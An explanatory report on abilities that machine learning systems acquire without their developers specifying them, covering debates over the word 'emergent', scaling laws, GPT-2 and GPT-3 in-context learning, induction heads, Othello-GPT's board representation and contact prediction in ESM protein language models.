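# Abilities that developers did not specify in language models and other machine learning systems

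## What counts as an ability nobody specified

An unspecified ability is the ability to do a task that a system's developers did not make a training goal. Machine learning systems often have such abilities. For example, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text can also translate, add numbers and write computer programs. Models trained only on protein or DNA sequences have also turned out to have unspecified abilities.

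People usually call such abilities "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes much of the confusion in public debate to people using the word to mean different things. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how developers make the models.

### How developers train a language model

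A neural network multiplies the numbers that go in by other numbers, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers to produce an output. Most of its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters. They start out random and a training algorithm adjusts them, so nobody sets them by hand.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual next token. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, one half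 gives 0.69, and complete confidence in the right token gives zero. The algorithm repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a leading model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, and the only task its developers have specified so far is predicting the next token.

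Later stages of training add others. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check may test the answer. These stages can turn an unspecified ability into a specified one. For example, arithmetic was not a training goal for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but it becomes one when a developer rewards a model for solving mathematics problems.

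If a user puts a few worked examples of a new task into the input, a large model will often continue the pattern without further training or any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A test that supplies a few examples is called few-shot, and one that supplies none is called zero-shot.

Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data or the computation that goes into training it. When developers raise all three together, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they can fit in advance on small models. In its simplest form this scaling law reads L ≈ a·N^(−b), where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and a and b are constants taken from the fit. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line. If b were 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters would have a loss about a fifth lower, and the next tenfold increase would take off a fifth of what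 was left. (The line cannot go on for ever, because text is never perfectly predictable.)

A scaling law predicts a model's overall loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The loss is an average over all the data, and any one task is a tiny part of that data. Three-digit sums make up so little of ordinary text that a model could go from getting almost all of them wrong to getting almost all of them right while its average loss barely changed. They compare this to the weather, where a season is easier to predict than a day.

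Later attempts to extend scaling laws to tasks have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit to a linear law in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. Predicting task scores from loss works better than predicting them from model size, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to ability only as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Two models with equal losses but different training data may be good at different things.

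### Two meanings of "emergent"

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) sums up the popular usage: a model, once scaled up, suddenly displays capabilities that nobody explicitly taught it. This combines a claim about what the developers were aiming at with a claim about how abruptly performance rises with scale. Wei and colleagues built their influential 2022 definition on the second claim, defining emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In this report, "sudden emergence" means performance that is near chance in smaller models, rises sharply in larger ones, and could not be predicted from the smaller ones.

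Either can occur without the other.

| | Gradual improvement | Sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers did not specify the task** | Language models work better and better as simple recommendation systems as they grow | GPT-3 models get under 1% of three-digit additions right below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion |
| **Developers specified the task** | Speech recognition and translation systems improve smoothly with model size | A network trained on one algorithmic task stays at chance on new examples, then climbs towards a perfect score ("grokking") |

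The examples in the first three cells come from Ganguli and colleagues. The fourth, grokking, fits less closely. Researchers at OpenAI described it in 2022. A network first memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then begins to get them right as training continues. The improvement is sudden, but it comes from training a single model for longer rather than from increasing model size, so it is not sudden emergence in the strict sense.

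The addition example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters is wide. In a position paper titled *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) argue that models of intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth transition in cases like this.

Whether an ability counts as unspecified depends on the developer's aims as well as on the task. Translation is a specified task for a translation system but an unspecified one for a model trained only to predict text. The label does not depend on whether anyone was surprised, since a developer may fully expect a next-token predictor to pick up some French. An ability can also sit in a finished model for a long time before anybody thinks to try it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that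 with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

Rogers and Luccioni counted at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. Two are in the table. A third describes abilities that large models have and small models lack, and that appear sharply and unpredictably as models grow. A fourth describes whatever a model learned from its pretraining data, which is nearly the opposite of "not trained for". They suggest using "learned" for this last meaning.

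### The stricter meaning from complexity science

Physicists and complexity scientists used the word "emergence" before machine learning researchers did, and some of them object to its newer use. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that emergence requires a system to reorganise so that a new, simpler description of it becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do. In their view, neither surprise nor a sudden jump makes a property emergent.

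Their standard example is a fluid. A full molecular description of water must track the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. These quantities are called a coarse-graining because they omit detail that does not affect the prediction. Coarse-graining does not require an abrupt change.

They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

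- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state has its own description.
- **Compression.** The system uses compact internal representations of its data.
- **Novel bases.** It finds a small internal "alphabet" that encodes regularities.
- **Generalization.** What it acquires on one task serves for different ones.

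Language models are an awkward case because of how they get their structure. A fluid's complicated behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules, which the three call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous and highly structured body of human text. If training has in effect programmed a behaviour into the network, they would hardly call it emergent. They also use an analogy with programming that weakens any argument for emergence based on sudden jumps in performance. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer writes the last control loop and then work perfectly, but that jump is not emergence.

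Krakauer and colleagues come closest to accepting evidence of an unspecified ability in the case of OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network that nobody had built in. This result has nothing to do with scale, and it looks like compression. But a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact map, and Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that the network depends on the board representation to pick legal moves.

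For abilities in general, they think more basic evidence is missing. Nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities are new and general, that they do not rest on memorised examples or shortcuts, that simpler models lack them, or that they are unexpected given the training data. Test scores cannot provide the remaining evidence, because a score measures outward behaviour and their definition is about internal organisation.

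*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) starts from the same tradition but reaches the opposite conclusion. Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the abilities of neural networks are already emergent and that no further test is needed. Each artificial neuron does a simple, fully known calculation, but no one can work out from the neurons what the whole network will be able to do, or trace an ability back to the behaviour of particular neurons. The only way to find out what the network can do is to train it and look. This is partly because the system is nonlinear and extremely sensitive. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as redrawing all the starting weights.

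Havlík also objects to definitions that rest on scale. If people had only ever built very large models, they would never have seen small ones fail and could not call any ability emergent by comparison, but the abilities would have arisen in the same way. He considers sudden jumps, better metrics and thresholds in the loss to be surface features of one underlying process.

The thought experiment is a good argument against definitions by scale, but his own criterion admits too much. One of his main examples is a network that learns to recognise cats from pictures of cats, which is a fully specified task. CSET accepts this consequence and calls every ability of a neural network emergent in this broad sense. Rogers and Luccioni object that the philosophical notion fits a small network that sorts text by sentiment just as well as it fits large language models. A property that every trained network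 has cannot distinguish the abilities nobody asked for. The definition from Krakauer and colleagues is more selective, but it is very hard to apply because someone has to find the simpler description inside the network first. It also requires only "at least some" of five conditions, so two careful readers could disagree about the same model.

The physicist McKenzie (2025) takes a middle position in *Emergence*, a review covering topics from superconductors to sociology. He defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but he thinks nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

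Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for solving many problems with a few reusable ideas, as when physicists apply the inverse square law to gravity, sound and electricity. They deny that language models have shown it. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that people seldom do this either. He cites a classic experiment in which participants read a story containing a disguised solution to a medical puzzle. When the story was presented as part of a memory task, 3 of 15 participants produced the solution. This is a fair objection to the standard for intelligence, but it doesn't affect the definition of an emergent capability.

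### Why outsiders can seldom tell

None of these definitions establishes whether developers intended a particular model to perform a particular task. That depends on what the developers did, which often only they know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the public as having limited knowledge of how companies build their most advanced models, with patchy disclosure about training data, evaluations and the development process. It also finds that most developers do not track or disclose whether their training data included the questions from the tests whose results they report.

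Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not explicitly trained for" can mean either that the training data held nothing from which the model could have learned the task, or only that the developers did not know the data held plenty. In the second case, they say, developers are finding out what is on the Web by training a language model, which is very expensive. Their example of this case is ChatGPT's early chess. Its moves looked plausible but were often illegal, as one would expect from a model that had seen the many game records on the Web.

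The stronger reading requires proof that the training data contained neither the task, nor its answers, nor anything closely resembling them. Researchers can't prove this when the data is undisclosed. Rogers and Luccioni argued that nobody had shown it even for models with open data, because researchers had no method for tracing an output back to the amount and kind of text behind it. Writing new test questions is only a partial solution, since a new question may closely resemble an old one. New questions also may not stay private. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default terms let it train on what researchers typed into GPT-3 through its programming interface, including their trickiest test cases.

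In this report, an ability is unspecified if the task was not a goal of the developers, even if the model was exposed to it in training. This is a weaker claim than no exposure, but it is still hard to check, because a company may fine-tune a model on a task or reward it in reinforcement learning without ever mentioning it. Such training can also affect how predictable abilities appear. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the target tasks after pretraining makes performance on them look more predictable, so a smooth curve across several commercial models may partly reflect which tasks their developers chose to train them on.

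The clearest cases come from base models with a published objective and biological models trained only on sequences, because anyone can read what the training rewarded and see that it did not include the task. With a commercial chatbot, an outsider can usually establish only that the developer has not announced the task as a goal.

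## How learning to predict text teaches other tasks

Pretraining rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. In some passages, the model can't predict that token well without also doing another task. Suppose the training text contains this line: He muttered "le chien a mangé mes chaussures", which means "the dog has eaten my shoes".

English habits alone would mislead a model at the last word, "shoes", because English sentences about what a dog ate often end in "homework". A model that knows only those habits might give "homework" a probability of 0.6 and "shoes" 0.02, for a loss of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A model that can connect "chaussures" with "shoes" might give "shoes" 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. (These probabilities are invented.) Training shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it strengthens whatever links the French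 word to the English one, even if nobody has marked the sentence as a translation exercise.

A single sentence of this kind might teach only one pair of words. Millions of pages contain many more such sentences, with different words in different orders, and a model has little room to store each one separately. Learning patterns that hold for French in general lowers the loss on all of them, including those the model has not yet been trained on.

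*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, states the argument in terms of probabilities. A language model computes the probability of a whole text as a product, p(x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), where each s is a token. A translation system estimates p(output | input), and a system with many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). In written language, the task, input and output can all be parts of the same sequence, such as an instruction to translate followed by an English sentence and its French translation. The loss that a translation system minimises is therefore the part of the language model's loss that comes from the French tokens, so a model that predicted every token as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.

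This applies only to a perfect model, and real training stops well short of one. In preliminary experiments on artificially tidy data, the team found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models with explicit supervision. They only speculated that the same would happen with the untidy text of the web. Small models are also less likely to learn such tasks because, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out, any one task makes up a tiny part of the loss. A model with few parameters therefore gains more from learning spelling, grammar and common phrases than from learning French.

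### From product reviews to GPT-3

An early case came from a much smaller system. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated 4,096 internal numbers, or units, and used them to predict the next byte. After a month of training, the researchers ran film reviews through the network and examined the units. One unit separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and a simple cut-off on its value classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this to only 92.9%. A strong method that others had trained on labelled reviews scored 91.9%, and the best system of the time scored 94.1%.

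The researchers then fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative to match, so the network was using the unit to make its predictions. It probably learned to track sentiment because doing so helps with prediction, since a review that begins with a complaint will probably continue with more complaints. The researchers could not explain why the network represented sentiment in a single unit.

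Sentiment wasn't part of the training objective, but the team chose product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. They also needed some labelled reviews to find the unit and set the cut-off. The advantage shrank outside product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and the network did poorly at judging how closely related two image captions were.

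OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, could classify sentiment without a fitted cut-off. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes how the model's developers gave it a sentence and compared the probabilities of "very positive" and "very negative" as the continuation. Accuracy on this test jumped at some point in training.

Radford and colleagues took the same approach to many tasks at once with GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and approved of. To test reading comprehension, the researchers gave it a document, a conversation about the document and the marker "A:", and took the text it generated next as the answer. It scored 55 out of 100, while people score about 89. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on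 more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some of the answers came from shortcuts, such as replying to a "who" question with any name from the document. To get summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read), which people on the web often write before a summary. Without it the score fell by 6.4 points, so the marker did prompt the model to summarize. Even so, the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences taken at random from the article.

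GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the team most, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, about 500 times less than researchers normally used for systems that learn without paired translations, though some of that French appeared next to its English equivalent. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, while the best system without paired training data scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. The gap between the two directions is consistent with learning from text prediction, since a model that has seen a great deal of English can use it to write the English translation. The paper describes these results as zero-shot, but the translation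 test included example pairs in the input, which would now be called few-shot.

These scores were modest, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) argued that they should improve with more data and computation, because the tasks are a subset of language modelling. OpenAI tested this with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. By 2020, developers expected abilities like translation even though they had not specified them.

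### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. They gave each model an instruction with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100. Larger models were generally better at in-context learning, meaning that they gained more from the examples.

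GPT-3's scores on some of the tasks behave very differently as examples are added:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated (% correct) | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
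| Restoring a word spelled backwards (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A single example nearly doubled GPT-3's score for translating Romanian into English, and 63 more added less than a point. One example can't teach a language, so the knowledge of Romanian must already have been in the model's parameters, and the example mainly made clear what kind of output to produce. A test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage shows the same thing. Language models tend to offer a word that continues the passage instead of one that ends it. Several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points to 86.4%, but a single example lowered it, and the format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

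GPT-3's performance on the word puzzles looks more like learning. It could hardly do them from an instruction alone, it kept improving as it was given more examples, up to 100, and few people would have written out such artificial puzzles on the web. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seems to learn these tasks when tested, but they could not be certain that the training data lacked them. That doubt is reasonable, because people do write words with stray spaces and symbols between the letters. They took no position on whether in-context learning in general involves learning a new task or recognising one from training, but their results suggest that it depends on the task.

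"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a check on whether GPT-3 had memorized answers to arithmetic problems. A search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test, each written in two ways, found 17 of them. A similar search for 2,000 subtractions found two. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling sums. But it had not acquired a general method. With examples in the input, it got every two-digit addition right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

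Predicting a vast amount of text does not teach a model every task that people can express in text. When asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 was right 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance, and rephrasing the question didn't help. The team noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text.

### Induction heads

Researchers know how part of in-context learning works. GPT-2, GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. A head forms a query at each token, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes in information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Each layer has several heads, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

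*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that has just reached "Mrs" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied into every position a record of the token before it, so the position holding the start of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head attends to that position because its record matches the current token. The head then copies the start of "Dursley", which raises the probability of that token coming next. In general, after A B … A, the circuit predicts B.

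The circuit works for any A and B rather than storing particular pairs of words. The researchers identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where nothing memorised from training could help. The circuit can also make predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models with the circuit were better at predicting the later pieces of "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

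The circuit forms abruptly. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 models during training and measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training and about 0.4 soon afterwards. Because loss is logarithmic, a difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gets at position 50. Nearly all of the increase came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the induction heads appeared in the same period.

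The loss curve also has a bump there. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster. A skill such as addition would hardly show on a curve averaged over so much text, so the bump suggests a change that affects predictions almost everywhere. Every model with at least two layers went through this change, but ordinary one-layer models did not, as expected, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Like grokking, this is a sudden change within one model's training.

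Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, a caution that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats about this very case. Perhaps the model learns at that point to combine layers in general, and induction heads are one of several results. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. They replaced each key with a mixture of its own and the previous token's,

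k′ⱼ = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets the number α separately for every head and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. The researchers also deleted heads from finished models one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes experiments in which small transformers learned to choose the right label for an item from labelled examples in the input. Their loss dropped suddenly as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 of a percentage point. Those heads had contributed to the predictions earlier in training, so the models seem to have used a cruder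 method until the induction circuits formed.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not delete heads from their full-scale models, and they describe their evidence there as mostly correlational. They found some suggestive heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head tracked the words of the earlier versions in the order that the translation needed. Another was tested on lines like "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens. Matching by meaning may be the same operation as matching identical tokens, applied to the more abstract features that earlier layers compute, but nobody had traced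 that circuit in a large model.

The gap in loss that Olsson and colleagues measured stayed near 0.4 whatever the model's size, whereas GPT-3's advantage from worked examples grew with size. Either large models have something in addition to induction heads, or the measure misses part of what they gain. Olsson and colleagues give some support to the second possibility, because it is probably harder to take a fixed amount off a loss that is already low. In either case, induction heads explain how a model can continue a pattern in its input better than they explain why GPT-3 could use examples that its smaller versions could not. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports in-context learning in a model of DNA, so the behaviour isn't confined to human language.

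### A network that keeps track of a board

A model could in principle predict text from many correlations without representing anything that the text is about. It is difficult to test whether a model does this with ordinary language, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a web page. Board games make the test easier because their full state can be written down. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, but the record of a game lists only the squares where players moved.

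They trained their network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such records of random legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The board position could still be worked out because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, the moves and the fixed rules together determine exactly one position. After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all games. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

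The network had been trained to predict legal moves, but nobody had specified that it should keep a record of the board. Li and colleagues looked for such a record with probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only weight and add its inputs, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so its low error on the trained network depended on what the network had learned, not just on the probe's own ability to work out the board from the moves.

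A network might contain such information without using it. To test this, the team changed the network's internal activity until the probe reported one altered square, such as a white disc in place of a black one. They repeated the change layer by layer so that later layers would not undo it, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On positions that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most persuasive result in the study because the network cannot have memorised responses to those positions.

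Later work showed that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, although Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The original linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. When the squares are labelled by player instead, linear probes work well and simple vector addition is enough to control the network's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) recovered the board with a linear probe from a single-layer version. Such a shallow network may build its representation without replaying the game move by move, which would be consistent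 with the "bag of heuristics" that Krakauer and colleagues cite against a strong reading of Othello-GPT.

The quality of the internal board also depended heavily on the training data. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on about 112,000 championship games between human players. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe of its board was wrong on 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The researchers also measured which squares influenced each predicted move. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on human games also drew on many others, as expected if it was learning to imitate good play. The human games were both far fewer and different in kind, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of quantity and kind. Web text is plentiful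 but otherwise more like the human games, because people write for a purpose rather than sampling evenly from everything that could be written. Language models therefore have to learn from much less orderly evidence than the random games, which were close to ideal for learning the rules.

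## What protein models learn from predicting hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each one in the chain a residue. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters, often a few hundred long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have the strings for billions of proteins but far fewer shapes. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures found by experiment, holds a little over 250,000 (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Biologists*).

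A protein language model is usually a transformer trained on these strings. Some predict the next residue, as GPT-3 predicts the next token, but the best-known ones fill in blanks. The training algorithm picks some of the residues at random, usually 15%, and hides most of them. The model then gives a probability to each amino acid at those positions. The loss for one protein is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible residues),

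where xᵢ is the true amino acid at position i and the sum runs over the selected positions. The model can use the residues on both sides of a gap. Nothing in the loss refers to the protein's shape, its function or the effect of a mutation.

The task still carries information about shape because of how proteins evolve. Suppose a positively charged lysine (K) touches a negatively charged glutamate (E) in the folded protein. Their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation turns the K into a second E, the two repel each other and the protein may no longer fold properly. Organisms with this mutation tend to leave fewer descendants, unless another mutation turns the original E into a K. After millions of years, related proteins in different species will mostly have K and E at these positions, or E and K, and rarely two of the same.

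If one of the two residues is hidden and both arrangements are equally common, a model that ignores the partner can do no better than a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that uses the partner might give the right residue a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11 (these numbers are invented). Training therefore strengthens whatever in the model connects the two positions, even if they are hundreds of residues apart in the chain.

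Biologists used this pattern long before protein language models existed. They collect a protein's relatives, line them up in a multiple sequence alignment so that matching positions share a column, and look for columns that vary together. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, takes such an alignment as an input. A language model normally takes one protein at a time, so it has to store the statistics of many protein families in its parameters. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* notes in a comparison of structure predictors that the ESM models, this section's main example, were trained without any alignments or structures.

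### Reading contacts from attention

An attention head uses weights to move information between positions. For a protein of L residues, these weights form an L × L table called an attention map. A contact map is a table of the same size, with a 1 where two residues touch and a 0 where they don't. Residues usually count as touching if they are within 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other.

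Vig and colleagues compared the two kinds of map in 2020 and found attention heads that concentrated on pairs of residues in contact. Rao and colleagues turned the comparison into a standard test in 2021. They combined the maps from all the heads with a logistic regression,

p(i and j touch) = σ(β₀ + Σ βₕ·aₕ(i, j)),

where aₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to the pair, adjusted so that the order of the two residues doesn't matter, and σ turns the total into a probability. The largest model in the latest ESM generation has 80 layers of 40 heads, which makes 3,200 maps.

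Researchers fit the β values to proteins of known structure, but they need very few such proteins. Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a 2026 preprint about that model, describe a regression fitted on 20 proteins and tested on 20,775 others. Twenty proteins are too few for a regression to learn how proteins fold, just as one example was too few for GPT-3 to learn Romanian. The regression can only weight the maps and add them up, so the information about contacts must come mostly from the language model. The test does use labels, much as OpenAI's team needed some labelled reviews to find the sentiment unit.

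The usual score is precision at L, or P@L. For a protein of 300 residues, researchers take the 300 pairs that the regression rates most likely to touch, out of 44,850 possible pairs, and calculate the share that do. They leave out pairs that are close together in the chain, since neighbours touch however the protein folds. Yoo's slides require a separation of at least 24 positions, whereas EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, which announced the same models, requires only 6, so their scores are not comparable.

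### The ESM models

ESM stands for Evolutionary Scale Modeling, a project that began at Facebook AI. Some of its researchers later founded the company EvolutionaryScale, and the non-profit Biohub now publishes the models.

Rives and colleagues published the first major results in 2021. *Comparative Analysis on Alignment-Based and Pretrained Feature Representations*, a study of DNA-binding proteins, reports that they trained on 250 million sequences containing 86 billion amino acids. They tested whether the model's internal numbers held information about biology. According to *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, the tests included recognising distantly related proteins and predicting contacts between amino acids and secondary structure (the local coils and strands within a fold). Their 650-million-parameter model, ESM-1b, did best on a range of structure tests among the language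 models they compared that took a single sequence as input.

Meier and colleagues followed in the same year with ESM-1v, which they used to estimate the effects of mutations. It consists of five models with the same architecture and training set but different random seeds. In 2023 Lin and colleagues published ESM-2, a series of models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* puts ESM-2's training data at roughly 65 million distinct sequences, and *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) puts the amount of training at one trillion tokens, so the models were trained on the same data many times over.

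The current generation is ESM Cambrian, or ESMC, whose models have 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. They trained on about 2.8 billion sequences and 6.2 trillion tokens. Much of the new data is metagenomic, meaning that it comes from sequencing everything in a sample of soil or seawater without first growing the organisms. EvolutionaryScale found that the 300-million-parameter ESMC matched the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 at predicting contacts. The 600-million-parameter ESMC rivalled the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and came close to the 15-billion-parameter version, and the largest ESMC beat them all by a wide margin. In his slides, Yoo attributes the levelling-off of ESM-2 to its small training set, about 1/56 the size of ESMC's. But the ESMC models also have a different architecture and trained for longer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

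Contact prediction is an ability that developers did not specify, and it improves gradually. EvolutionaryScale fitted a line to results from small training runs and used it to predict the contact precision of the full-sized models. Their actual precision was close to the prediction. This ability may follow the amount of training so closely because contacts affect many of the residues in a folded protein, whereas sums are rare in ordinary text.

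ESMC also holds information about function. Its developers used unlabeled data to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a small set of active features. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that this produced about 16,000 features, which an automated pipeline then matched to known biology using labels from protein databases. In the 6-billion-parameter model, information about distant contacts was strongest in the later layers, and information about the type of reaction an enzyme speeds up was strongest in the middle layers.

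### From contacts to a full structure

A contact map gives only a rough idea of a protein's shape. ESM language models trained only on sequences do not produce a structure prediction, which gives the coordinates of every atom. To get one, researchers add further networks and train them on known structures.

The first such system, ESMFold, uses ESM-2 to turn the sequence into lists of numbers. A folding module turns these into a description of each pair of residues, and a structure module turns that description into coordinates. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that the developers trained the added modules on structures from the Protein Data Bank and on about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. The developers therefore specified structure prediction as a task for ESMFold, but not for ESM-2.

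The parts added to the language model contribute much of the structural information. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) measured how well relations between residues could be identified from the folding module's internal numbers, compared with those from ESM-2. AUROC improved by up to 0.32, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The part of the module that describes pairs of residues was 91% geometric, while the part that describes single residues kept most of what came from the language model. *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the amount of structural information in a language model's output depends on the model and the task.

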